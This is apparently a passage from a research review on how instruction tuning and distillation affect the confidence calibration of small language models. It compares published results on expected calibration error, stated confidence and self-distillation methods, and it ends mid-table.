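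How larger student models express doubt could help distinguish the imitation view from the ability view. If larger students remain just as sure of their wrong answers when their teachers see the solutions, then increasing scale does not fix this problem with that kind of training. If they instead become more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, with no change in training method, that would support the ability view.

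The dispute over containment depends mostly on facts about deployment, such as how many small models run without a filter and how often their users act on an answer without checking it. Laboratory attack success rates do not measure these.

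## How instruction tuning changes calibration in small and large models

Testing a base model and its tuned version on the same questions is the most direct way to see how instruction tuning changes calibration, and doing this at two sizes shows whether calibration worsens more in the smaller model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six such pairs of open models, from three families, on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The smaller model in each family has 4 or 8 billion parameters and the larger has 27 to 70 billion.

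The researchers first measured each model's confidence by the probabilities it gave the answer letters. To separate the effect of training from the effect of the chat template, they tested each tuned model with both the plain exam-style prompt they gave the base model and its normal chat format.

| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned (chat) | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned, chat | Rise, base to chat |
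|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

Instruction tuning made every model more accurate but worse calibrated. On average, it raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.13. The chat template added another 1.1 points to accuracy and 0.03 to ECE. Within each family, ECE rose at least about twice as much in the smaller model as in the larger one.

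Before tuning, the smaller Gemma was better calibrated than the larger one, and the two Qwen3 models were nearly equal, so the small models' disadvantage on this test arises after pre-training. It also depends heavily on who tuned the model, since Gemma 3 27B lost more calibration than Llama 3.1 8B, which is less than a third of its size.

### How much of the gap is accuracy

A model that put 100 percent on every answer it chose would have an ECE equal to its error rate, because its confidence would exceed its accuracy by exactly the share of answers it got wrong. The tuned Gemma 3 4B is at this limit. It gets 41.9 percent of the questions wrong, and both its ECE and its Brier score are 0.42. (The paper describes these scores as covering all four options, but they are too high for that. Total certainty would then give this model only 0.21. They fit a measure taken on the chosen answer alone.)

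If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE divided by its error rate is the fraction of the gap between its accuracy and 100 percent that its average confidence has crossed. In the chat format, this ratio is 0.54 for the smaller Llama and 0.53 for the larger, 0.89 and 0.82 for the two Qwen3 models, and 1.0 and 0.96 for the two Gemmas. Tuning therefore moved the small and large models in each family across almost the same fraction of that gap. The smaller model ended up with the larger ECE mainly because it was wrong more often.

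The confidence that models state in words shows the same pattern. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, asked eleven tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters for an answer and a confidence score out of 100. The median score was between 80 and 100 for every model on both tests. On ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, the Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters had accuracies of 25.5, 72.6 and 89.2 percent and ECEs of 0.69, 0.22 and 0.07. Adding each model's accuracy to its ECE gives an average confidence of roughly 94, 95 and 96 percent. Shen writes that calibration improves with size "because accuracy climbs toward a fixed confidence level". The study included no base models, so it doesn't show how tuning changed calibration.

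This suggests that larger models aren't necessarily less overconfident, but the small model's overconfidence is still a problem. A user who reads "95 percent sure" from a 1-billion-parameter model that is right a quarter of the time is badly misled, whatever the cause.

The average level of confidence, at least, is easy to correct. Shen used 200 questions with known answers to fit a formula, called Platt scaling, that converts stated confidence into a more realistic number. This reduced the smallest Gemma's ECE on ARC-Challenge from 0.69 to 0.03. A simpler method, temperature scaling, only reduced it to 0.26. Temperature scaling shrinks confidence towards 50 percent but never below it, so a model that is right 25 percent of the time stays overconfident. Even Platt scaling mostly just shows the user that this model is guessing. It doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence, so it can't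 make confidence any better at picking out the right ones.

### Asking a model how sure it is

Few users see the probability a model assigns to an answer letter, so Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated their comparison with the three methods that ask a model for its confidence in each of the four options. The table shows how much ECE rose from the base model to the tuned model in its chat format.

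| Model | Answer letters | Probability of "true" | Stated percentage | Chosen phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

Tuning still made every model's calibration worse, but the larger Llama and Qwen3 models now worsened more than the smaller ones by all three methods. Only Gemma kept the original pattern. Part of the change comes from where the models started. With stated percentages, the base Llama 3.1 70B had an ECE of 0.17 and the 8B model 0.35, so the larger model had more room to get worse. It was still better calibrated than the 8B model after tuning (0.41 against 0.51). In Qwen3 the order reversed, with the larger model finishing at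 0.68 and the smaller at 0.65.

The reversal in Llama comes from the chat template. With the plain prompt, tuning raised the stated-percentage ECE of the 8B model by 0.30 and that of the 70B model by only 0.04. The larger Qwen3 model lost more calibration than the smaller one with either prompt. The evidence that small models lose more calibration is therefore fairly strong for answer probabilities but weak for stated percentages, which are what a user would read.

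### Answers in the assistant's turn

The chat template also affects calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave models a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They placed the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had just given it, or in the user's message.

Models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn, as if it were their own, than when it appeared in the user's message. The average difference was 16 percentage points for confidence measured by the probability of "true", 18 for stated percentages and 27 for phrases. Only one of the four options can be correct, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100 percent. Depending on the method, the total ranged from 135 to 243 percent for answers in the user's message and from 198 to 315 percent for answers in the assistant's turn.

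Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. They suggest that a model implicitly treats an answer in its own turn as one it had reason to give. The researchers placed all four options, including the three wrong ones, in the assistant's turn. The model had not chosen most of these answers, so their position in the conversation was enough to raise its confidence. One plausible origin is the tuning data, in which the text after the assistant's marker is nearly always a good answer.

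The effect is the opposite of what sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user, would produce, since sycophancy would have raised confidence in the user's answers. The effect also appeared in arithmetic problems, in questions without listed options and in OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2. It does not consistently grow or shrink with model size. When models stated their confidence as a percentage, the difference was 8 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.5 for the 70B model, but 20 for Qwen3 4B and 35 for Qwen3 30B.

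It also suggests a remedy that needs no training. A developer can put the model's answer into a new user message and ask for a confidence there. For Qwen3 4B, this lowered the ECE of chosen phrases from 0.54 to 0.13, well below the base model's 0.41. But the same model hardly improved when confidence was measured by the probability of "true". On a phone, the extra question takes some time and battery, though much less than a second model would.

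### When higher confidence is better calibration

Tuning does not necessarily make models too confident, and a rise in confidence is not necessarily bad. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) tested base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of multiple-choice questions. When they computed confidence from answer probabilities, tuning worsened ECE in all nine comparisons. When they asked the models to state the probability that their chosen answer was correct, tuning improved ECE in six of the nine.

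Their results for Llama show how this can happen:

| Test | Accuracy, base → tuned | Stated confidence | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 82.2% → 82.2% | 49.2% → 90.4% | 0.33 → 0.09 |
| CommonsenseQA | 70.8% → 75.9% | 46.8% → 91.1% | 0.24 → 0.16 |
| MMLU | 64.1% → 68.4% | 48.2% → 91.8% | 0.17 → 0.24 |

On ARC-Easy, the base model was right 82 percent of the time, but its average stated confidence was only 49 percent. Tuning did not change its accuracy but raised its confidence by 41 points, which took it from badly underconfident to mildly overconfident. On MMLU, where the questions are harder, the tuned model's high confidence made calibration worse. Its average stated confidence is about 91 percent on all three tests, so how well calibrated it looks depends on how hard the questions are.

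This helps explain why Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the calibration of stated confidence always got worse. They asked about all four options, only one of which is correct, so a general rise in confidence was unlikely to help. Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the answer the model had selected, which was usually right. Their method is closer to real use, since a user normally sees only the selected answer, but asking about every option is better at revealing a model that would endorse anything.

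A poorly calibrated model can also have an average confidence close to its accuracy. The tuned Qwen2.5-7B answered 71.7 percent of MMLU questions correctly and stated an average confidence of 68.7 percent, but its ECE was 0.30. It must have been much too confident on some questions and much too doubtful on others.

Proskurina and colleagues also asked each model for five explanations of its answer. After tuning, the explanations resembled one another more in all nine comparisons. Regenerating an answer several times to check whether it stays the same therefore gives weaker evidence than the agreement suggests.

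None of these models is small by the definition used here. The experiment is good evidence about how tuning affects confidence, but it can't show whether a 2-billion-parameter model would respond the same way.

### Which part of the training does the damage

Instruction tuning in released models usually combines supervised training on example responses with some form of preference or reinforcement learning. There is a mathematical reason to expect these to affect calibration differently. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and on questions like it the first is right 60 percent of the time. If the model gives the first answer with probability *c*, its average cross-entropy loss is

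$$L(c) = -0.6\log c - 0.4\log(1-c)$$

which is lowest at *c* = 0.6. A model at 0.7 can reduce its loss by becoming less confident. If training instead gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is

$$R(c) = 0.6c + 0.4(1-c) = 0.4 + 0.2c$$

which is highest at *c* = 1. The best policy under this reward is to give the likelier answer every time. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, which limits the effect but doesn't change its direction.

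In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) develop the first half of this argument into a theory of why base models are calibrated. Pre-training should remove any miscalibration that the model could easily correct. A model can correct its confidence if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to arrive at each answer. They tested this on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each question they sampled 50 responses, grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence.

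Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with under a billion parameters. Many of the tuned models were not, and most of the poorly calibrated ones were overconfident. Among overconfident models, accuracy limited how large the calibration error could be but otherwise had little relation to it, which agrees with the ratios above. Nakkiran and colleagues contrast their base-model result with a 2022 finding by Kadavath and colleagues that the calibration of base models on multiple-choice questions can improve with size.

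They also compared three versions of Mistral-7B from the same lineage. The base model and the version with only supervised training were better calibrated, while the version that then went through direct preference optimization was significantly worse. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the same contrast in a small model, Qwen3-4B, trained on identical data by different methods. Supervised training gave well-calibrated confidence, while preference optimization and reinforcement learning degraded it. Size can't explain this difference, because every method was applied to the same model.

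Supervised training alone can still damage calibration, as Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) found in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*. The two papers probably disagree because they used different training data. *Know When You're Wrong* trained on correct answers to the kinds of task it then tested. General instruction data consist of conversations, and a model can learn to predict those well without learning how often its exam answers are right. Huang, Lu and Zeng also suggest that tuning makes the model's internal representations of different inputs less distinct, which earlier work has linked to poor calibration on unfamiliar data.

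Their remedy, label smoothing, changes the target of the training. Ordinary training asks the model to put all its probability on the next token in the example. With label smoothing, the target for token *k* is

$$t_k = (1-\beta)\,\mathbb{1}[k = y] + \frac{\beta}{K}$$

where *y* is the token in the example, *K* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and β is usually 0.1. The model then aims for about 90 percent on the example's token, with the rest spread evenly, and total certainty no longer minimizes the loss. After training on a dataset called Tulu3Mixture, Gemma2-2B had an ECE of 0.34 on MMLU without smoothing and 0.02 with it. Its accuracy was 53 percent either way.

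In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), a group that includes some of the same researchers, extended the experiment to 42 languages. They trained three models on each of three datasets and tested them on GlobalMMLU, a translated version of MMLU. The table gives average ECE.

| Training | Gemma2-2B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
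|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Alpaca | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| OpenHermes | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Tulu3Mixture | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| OpenHermes, label smoothing | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Tulu3Mixture, label smoothing | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The small model, Gemma2-2B, lost the most calibration with every dataset. Accuracy doesn't explain all of this, because after training on OpenHermes it was as accurate as Mistral-7B (both 37 percent) but its ECE was six times as high. Label smoothing almost eliminated the difference for two of the three datasets, but it helped less with Alpaca, where the small model's ECE fell only to 0.17. These results are the best evidence in this area that a small model can lose more calibration from ordinary training and still respond well to a better method.

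The pattern was less regular on MMLU-ProX, a harder test in 29 languages with up to ten options per question. Mistral-7B's calibration on this test improved slightly after training on OpenHermes or Tulu3Mixture, and the small model had the lowest ECE of the three after training on Tulu3Mixture.

Confidence also rose in languages absent from the training data. In Yoruba, it rose while accuracy stayed the same. But the models did not become equally confident in every language. Training on OpenHermes inflated Gemma2-2B's confidence in both Amharic and English, but left it lower in Amharic. Its accuracy after training was 28 percent in Amharic and 53 percent in English, with an ECE of 0.19 and 0.31 respectively. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 47 percent in Amharic and 84 percent in English.

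*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that training keeps damaging calibration because developers optimize for accuracy and generally don't measure calibration. Developers could notice most of this damage with tests they already run, since expected calibration error (ECE) is as easy to get from MMLU as accuracy.

### Separating size from recipe

"Tuning" meant something different in each family, which weakens the comparisons between released models in a way that better statistics can't fix. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3 says that its smaller models, including the 4B and the 30B, acquired their chat abilities largely by distillation from bigger Qwen3 models. Google's report on Gemma 3 describes distillation in pre-training at every size, and again from a large tuned teacher afterwards. For these two families, the rise in ECE is the combined effect of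 instruction tuning and distillation, and Zhang and colleagues found that one kind of distillation leaves students almost completely certain. Llama 3.1 is a cleaner case, although Meta used its largest model to improve the smaller ones during post-training. It also had the smallest rise in ECE, which fits the view that distillation contributes to the rise, but three families are far too few to establish it.

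Parameter counts are also misleading, because Qwen3 30B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. It stores far more than the 4B model but does slightly less computation per token, so the comparison is better evidence about the effect of stored knowledge than about the effect of computation.

Huang, Lu and Zeng came closest to keeping training the same across model sizes. They trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on the same instruction data and found that label smoothing helped less as the models got smaller. They argue that a small model with a large vocabulary has difficulty becoming overconfident. The final layer computes a score for every token from an internal vector, and a shorter vector limits how far one token's score can rise above the rest. They attribute the large effect on Gemma2-2B to an unusual design feature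 that caps these scores.

This would make small models less prone to overconfidence, contrary to what most of the other evidence suggests. The limit exists mathematically, but it can't matter much at 4 billion parameters, because the tuned Gemma 3 4B reached almost total certainty with one of the largest vocabularies in use. It may matter at 1 billion parameters. The two smaller Llamas are a more complicated case because Meta pruned them from a larger model and then distilled larger ones into them.

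A decisive experiment would start from base models of several sizes that share the same design and pre-training data and were trained without a teacher model. Ai2's Olmicro family is a promising candidate. Ai2 trained its members on different amounts of text, but researchers could use the intermediate checkpoints to match those amounts more closely. The family has no model of 7 to 9 billion parameters, so researchers would also need one built in the same way.

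The researchers would then train every model with the same two recipes, one with supervised training only and one that adds preference training, using responses written by people. They would choose the learning rate for each size by a common rule and repeat each run several times. They would measure calibration after every stage, as *BaseCal* (2026) did for Ai2's earlier OLMo 2, and record both answer probabilities and stated confidence.

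Researchers would also have to compare the models at equal accuracy, for example by giving a 1-billion-parameter model easy questions and an 8-billion-parameter model harder ones, so that each is right about 70 percent of the time. Any remaining difference in expected calibration error (ECE) would then not be due to the small model making more mistakes. If the small model had a higher ECE under both training recipes, that would suggest that size itself matters. If the difference appeared only after preference training, developers of small models would know which stage to change.

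## What a distilled model learns about its own confidence

According to the imitation view, a student trained on a better-informed teacher's answers learns to state facts whether or not it knows them. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that fine-tune models on facts absent from their earlier training data.

### Training on unfamiliar facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues varied the share of new facts in a set of training questions. The models learned new facts much more slowly than facts consistent with their existing knowledge, and their tendency to hallucinate rose in proportion to the new facts they learned. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Kang and colleagues found that a model's hallucinated answers resemble the responses attached to the unfamiliar examples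 in its training data. If those responses are confident, the model also answers confidently when it lacks the relevant knowledge. The responses in distillation data are usually confident because the teacher had already learned the answers.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, repeated this kind of experiment mainly on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. They invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study, and taught the model some of these facts through further pre-training, so they knew exactly which ones it had learned. They then fine-tuned it on questions about all four attributes. In some versions, every question about one attribute concerned people who had not appeared in the model's earlier training.

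The test used other people, whose details the model had learned in pre-training. Its accuracy on the affected attribute fell by more than half compared with a model fine-tuned only on familiar facts. Accuracy fell less on the other three attributes and on real facts from Wikidata. Unfamiliar training examples had damaged the model's use of facts it had already learned. Dang and colleagues traced this to the model attending less to the person's name and relying more on the wording of the question.

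The mixture of examples mattered as much as their number. When the training data kept some familiar facts about an attribute, accuracy declined slowly until unfamiliar facts made up most of the data, but when it kept none, even a few unfamiliar examples did severe damage. This is a particular risk for small student models, since a topic that is partly familiar to an 8-billion-parameter model may be entirely new to one with 1 billion. However, a small amount of familiar material near the end of training undid much of the harm.

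These experiments measured wrong answers, not confidence, and the new facts did not come from a teacher model. The imitation argument claims that unfamiliar examples teach a model to make things up, and that the model becomes more confident as it does so. The experiments support the first claim better than the second.

### Copying the teacher's probabilities

A student can also pick up overconfidence from the teacher's token probabilities. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), the teacher averaged 74.5 percent confidence on multiple-choice algebra problems but was right only 44.7 percent of the time. A student trained on its probabilities averaged 48 percent confidence and was right 26.6 percent of the time.

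The researchers then trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the answer from the teacher's internal activations. The probe was 52 percent confident and 50.3 percent accurate. A student trained on the probe's probabilities was 35.5 percent confident and 29.4 percent accurate. Using these better-calibrated targets reduced the student's overconfidence from 21 points to 6. Both students were much less confident than their targets, so a student doesn't simply copy its teacher's level of confidence.

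A well-calibrated teacher doesn't guarantee a well-calibrated student. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, explains that a reliability estimate fitted to the teacher will be too optimistic in situations that the teacher could handle and the student can't. In a task with many steps, the student's errors also lead to situations that never came up for the teacher. The survey found that researchers have hardly tested whether calibration carries over to smaller student agents.

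### A teacher that has seen the solution

Zhang and colleagues give the most developed account of how distillation affects confidence. Their teacher and student are the same model, but only the teacher sees the privileged context. In self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), this context is a correct example from the dataset. In self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), it is one of the model's own attempts that an automatic checker has marked correct. The student writes an answer that ends with a line such as "Confidence: 0.85", and the teacher scores every token, including the digits.

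Suppose the teacher, with the solution in view, is right 95 percent of the time and the student is right 40 percent of the time. The student should state a confidence of 0.40, but the teacher will favor values close to 1. If the student learns to state 0.95, its overconfidence gap is 55 points and its Brier score is 0.54, compared with 0.24 if it stated 0.40 every time.

Zhang and colleagues prove three propositions about this arrangement. Let μ(*x*) be the student's chance of being right on question *x*, and let μ<sub>T</sub>(*x*, *z*) be the teacher's chance of being right when it is also given context *z*.

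The proposition on the information gap concerns what a student can predict from the question alone. If the context affects the chance of being right, no function *g* of the question can reproduce the teacher's chance exactly, and the smallest possible average squared error is

$$\min_g \; \mathbb{E}\big[(\mu_T(X,Z) - g(X))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\mu_T(X,Z) \mid X)\big] > 0$$

Suppose half the contexts are useful hints that make the teacher right 70 percent of the time, and half are misleading hints that reduce this to 10 percent. The student doesn't have access to the teacher's hint, so its best estimate of the teacher's accuracy is the average, 40 percent, which leaves a squared error of 0.09.

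The proposition on entropy collapse concerns how widely a model spreads its probability. Entropy is the average of −log *p* over the possible outputs and is zero when the model is certain. With *H* for entropy, *A* for the model's written reasoning and *I* for the information that the context adds about it,

$$H(A \mid X, Z) = H(A \mid X) - I(A; Z \mid X)$$

so a teacher with useful context always has lower entropy than a model without it. If a student splits its probability 40 to 60 between two answers, its entropy is 0.97 bits. A teacher that splits it 95 to 5 has an entropy of 0.29 bits. Training with the reverse KL divergence pushes the student towards the narrower distribution.

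According to the proposition on optimism bias, developers choose contexts because they help. When they do help, the teacher's average chance of being right is higher than the student's. In the example, the difference is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55, so a student that copies the teacher's confidence perfectly is overconfident by 0.55.

These results don't settle whether a distilled model becomes overconfident on new questions. The information-gap proof assumes that the teacher's success, averaged over contexts, equals the student's. That holds for the mixed hints above, but in real training nearly every context contains a correct solution. The teacher's average success is then 95 percent, so 95 percent is also the best prediction of its success. The optimism result fits that case, but it follows almost immediately from the assumption that the contexts help. The entropy result is about the teacher. A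 student that has learned to solve the problem should also have lower entropy, so its overconfidence on new questions has to be measured directly.

Another, simpler possible cause is that the teacher is just repeating a number from its prompt. In the SDFT prompt that Zhang and colleagues print in full, the correct example shown to the teacher ends with "Confidence: 1.0". Their experiments don't separate this effect from the effect of knowing the solution.

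### Whether distillation widens the gap

Zhang and colleagues conclude that distillation makes overconfidence worse. They tested Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions and on tool use, where the model must choose the right call to an outside program. Both are comparison models, not small ones. The table's last column divides stated doubt (100 percent minus mean confidence) by the error rate, so a model whose average confidence matched its accuracy would score 100 percent.

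| Model and task | Training | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap (points) | Doubt ÷ error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | Before | 31.0% | 89.7% | 58.7 | 15% |
| | SDFT | 49.1% | 97.2% | 48.1 | 6% |
| | SDPO | 80.6% | 93.5% | 12.9 | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | Before | 64.7% | 97.1% | 32.4 | 8% |
| | SDFT | 67.6% | 99.6% | 32.0 | 1% |
| | SDPO | 66.2% | 97.3% | 31.1 | 8% |
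| Olmo-3-7B, science | Before | 33.8% | 83.1% | 49.3 | 26% |
| | SDFT | 45.2% | 88.2% | 43.0 | 22% |
| | SDPO | 63.0% | 94.9% | 31.9 | 14% |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | Before | 54.4% | 91.1% | 36.7 | 20% |
| | SDFT | 67.6% | 98.1% | 30.5 | 6% |
| | SDPO | 68.0% | 98.5% | 30.5 | 5% |

Confidence rose in all eight comparisons, but accuracy rose more each time. The overconfidence gap, Zhang and colleagues' own measure, therefore shrank on the task used for training. A fairer version of their claim is that stated doubt mostly fell relative to how often the models were still wrong. It fell in six comparisons, stayed about the same in one and rose in one, so the distilled models usually gave less warning of their remaining mistakes.

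Their conclusion fits better when a model is tested on a different task from the one it was trained on. After SDFT on tool use, the gap on chemistry questions was 0.6 points larger than before training for Qwen3-8B and 8 points larger for Olmo-3-7B. After SDFT on chemistry, the gap on tool use was about half a point larger for both models. Only the 8-point increase is big enough to matter, but the gap never narrowed, because there was no large gain in accuracy to narrow it.

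Distillation can also make a model worse at ranking its answers by confidence. Zhang and colleagues measure this by strict pairwise ranking, the probability that a right answer has strictly higher confidence than a wrong one. Unlike AUROC, it gives no credit for ties. On tool use, SDFT reduced it from 0.396 to 0.085 for Qwen3-8B. Even if all the other pairs were ties, AUROC would be only 0.54, so the model's confidence had become almost useless for deciding which answers to trust. This is probably an extreme case, since the reported accuracies are consistent with a test of only 68 tasks, and ranking improved in six of the eight comparisons. The other decline was smaller, from 0.488 to 0.397 for Olmo-3-7B on science after SDFT.

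Zhang and colleagues used SDFT to train six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and mean confidence was close to 100 percent at every size. The smallest models make the most mistakes, so they have the largest gap between confidence and accuracy. Shen found the same pattern in models with ordinary tuning.

The paper calls this pattern the "Scaling Law of Miscalibration" and extends it to large commercial models, but its results for those models are mixed. On the chemistry questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro was 71.9 percent accurate and 99.7 percent confident. Claude Opus 4.6 was 83.8 percent accurate and equally confident, and GPT-5.2 was slightly underconfident. Size alone doesn't prevent overconfidence, but not every large model is overconfident.

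### What happens to words of doubt

Models can express doubt by giving a number at the end of an answer. Those that write out their reasoning also use words such as "wait" and "maybe" when they reconsider a step. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, counted how often ten such words appeared in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers to 100 math problems. They chose problems that the model usually got wrong.

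Without help, the model was right 30 percent of the time, and its answers averaged 182.5 doubt words and 13,054 tokens. With the full solution in its prompt, it was right 98 percent of the time, and its answers averaged 8.8 doubt words and 1,873 tokens. Much of the drop in doubt words reflects the shorter answers, but the rate also fell, from about 14 to 5 per thousand tokens.

Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its correct guided answers. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, fell from 54.8 to 20.2 percent. Training on 800 correct answers written without guidance reduced it only to 51.0 percent. Both sets contained only correct answers, so the damage came from the reasoning that led to the guided answers.

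Length could still be the cause, since the guided answers skipped most of the working. To check, Kim and colleagues penalized the ten words directly during ordinary reinforcement learning. Performance fell again, though by less than under SDPO. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), some of the same researchers told five models to solve problems without expressing doubt, then fine-tuned each on its own correct answers. All five scored lower on the AIME afterwards, with Qwen3-8B-Base falling from 16.7 to 3.3 percent.

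In one competition problem, the model had to count the ways to fill a grid with digits so that its rows and columns have given sums. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model checked the conditions repeatedly and found the right answer, 45. After SDPO, it worked out that each of three pairs of digits must add to 9, multiplied 10 × 10 × 10, and answered 1,000. It had already derived another condition that rules out most of those cases, but never applied it.

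In these experiments, SDPO hurt performance most in the small model. Qwen3-1.7B lost 45.9 percent of its performance and Qwen3-8B lost 12.1 percent when both wrote out their reasoning. Kim and colleagues suggest that expressing uncertainty matters more for models with less ability. But the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model lost 40.7 percent, so the choice of starting model may matter as much as its size.

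The same experiments independently test the prediction of entropy collapse, and only one of the two models showed the collapse. SDPO reduced the DeepSeek model's average entropy per token from 0.378 to 0.248. For Qwen3-8B without written reasoning, entropy barely changed, going from 0.100 to 0.099.

Losing doubt words isn't always harmful. Kim and colleagues point out that SDPO made answers shorter and more accurate on chemistry questions from the collection that Zhang and colleagues used. Those questions come in only six main types, so a model can learn a reliable procedure for each and has little need to reconsider. The loss matters more on unfamiliar problems, where a user most needs the model to notice a mistake.

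Self-distillation does not always remove these words. *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026) reports that they became more frequent during training with a related method. Wrong answers contained more of them than right ones, so they may often indicate that the model is stuck. Kim and colleagues describe a version of that method in which the teacher writes out long reasoning and the student at first does not. A student could learn to hesitate from such a teacher, which may explain why the words became more frequent.

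Weak students face another risk. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) found that on-policy distillation preserved much of the benefit of the teacher's context when the student's initial accuracy was above 60 percent, but was much less effective when it was lower. On problems that a student had failed in all 128 attempts, it produced only a marginal improvement, while training on text written by the teacher helped substantially. A small model that seldom succeeds may therefore gain little ability from on-policy distillation. The experiment did not measure confidence, but if the model's confidence rises anyway, its overconfidence gap will widen, unlike those in the table above.

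### When the teacher misjudges the student's work

A larger teacher can also mislead a student about which answers are good. Zhan, Jing and colleagues examined this in *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) with two small students, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-3-4B, and teachers of 8 to 32 billion parameters. They compared how on-policy distillation would score right and wrong answers that a student had written to the same question.

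With Qwen3-8B as the teacher, the wrong answer scored better than the right one on 36 percent of fairly hard math problems and on 60 percent of questions from SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge. With the 32-billion-parameter teacher, the SuperGPQA figure was 66 percent. Length may explain some of this, because the score adds up differences over every token, so a short wrong answer can beat a long right one. Even so, training on these scores will often reinforce a student's mistakes, and a bigger teacher doesn't solve the problem.

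Zhan and colleagues then changed the teachers deliberately. They fine-tuned one version of Qwen3-8B to agree more with a smaller model's probabilities and another to agree less, while rewarding both for right answers. (The "calibration" in the paper's subtitle means this adjustment, not the accuracy of confidence.) The two teachers were almost equally good at the math problems, at 66.3 and 65.1 percent, but their students were not:

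| Qwen3-1.7B student | Math problems | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 52.6% | 29.7% |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 50.2% | 45.7% |
| Teacher adjusted to agree more | 61.5% | 54.6% |
| Teacher adjusted to agree less | 21.5% | 12.3% |

Some of the failed students wrote fluent but false statements, some repeated the same words, and others reached the right answer, started to check it and switched to a wrong one. When the researchers had the teacher continue from the point where a student had the right answer, the teacher kept that answer 89 to 95 percent of the time.

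Zhan and colleagues attribute the false statements to overconfidence that students inherit from teachers whose own training rewarded guessing. This is a hypothesis, since they did not measure confidence and they observed the failures in students of teachers they had deliberately made bad. The students that abandoned right answers also complicate the argument that words of doubt are useful. Reconsidering an answer helps only if the model can tell whether the new one is better, and a distilled student may copy the hesitation without that ability.

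### Teaching the student its own success rate

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, which bases the confidence target on the student's own success rate, has five steps:

1. The student attempts each training question eight times without the privileged context.
2. A checker marks the attempts. If three of the eight are right, the student's success rate is 0.375.
3. The student writes another answer, and the training code replaces the confidence at the end of it with 0.375.
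4. The code makes the same replacement in the teacher's context, where the stated confidence is usually close to 1.
5. Training continues as before. The teacher's scores for the reasoning are effectively unchanged, but its scores for the final digits now favor 0.375.

The code repeats the attempts as training goes on, so the target rises as the student improves. Eight attempts give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of 17 percentage points for a student that is right 40 percent of the time, though the error should average out over many similar questions. With one attempt, the target can only be 0 or 1. Models trained with four or fewer attempts remained overconfident, and using more than eight added little.

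The table compares each method without and with the remedy. Ranking is the strict pairwise measure, for which higher is better.

| Method, model and task | Accuracy | ECE | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
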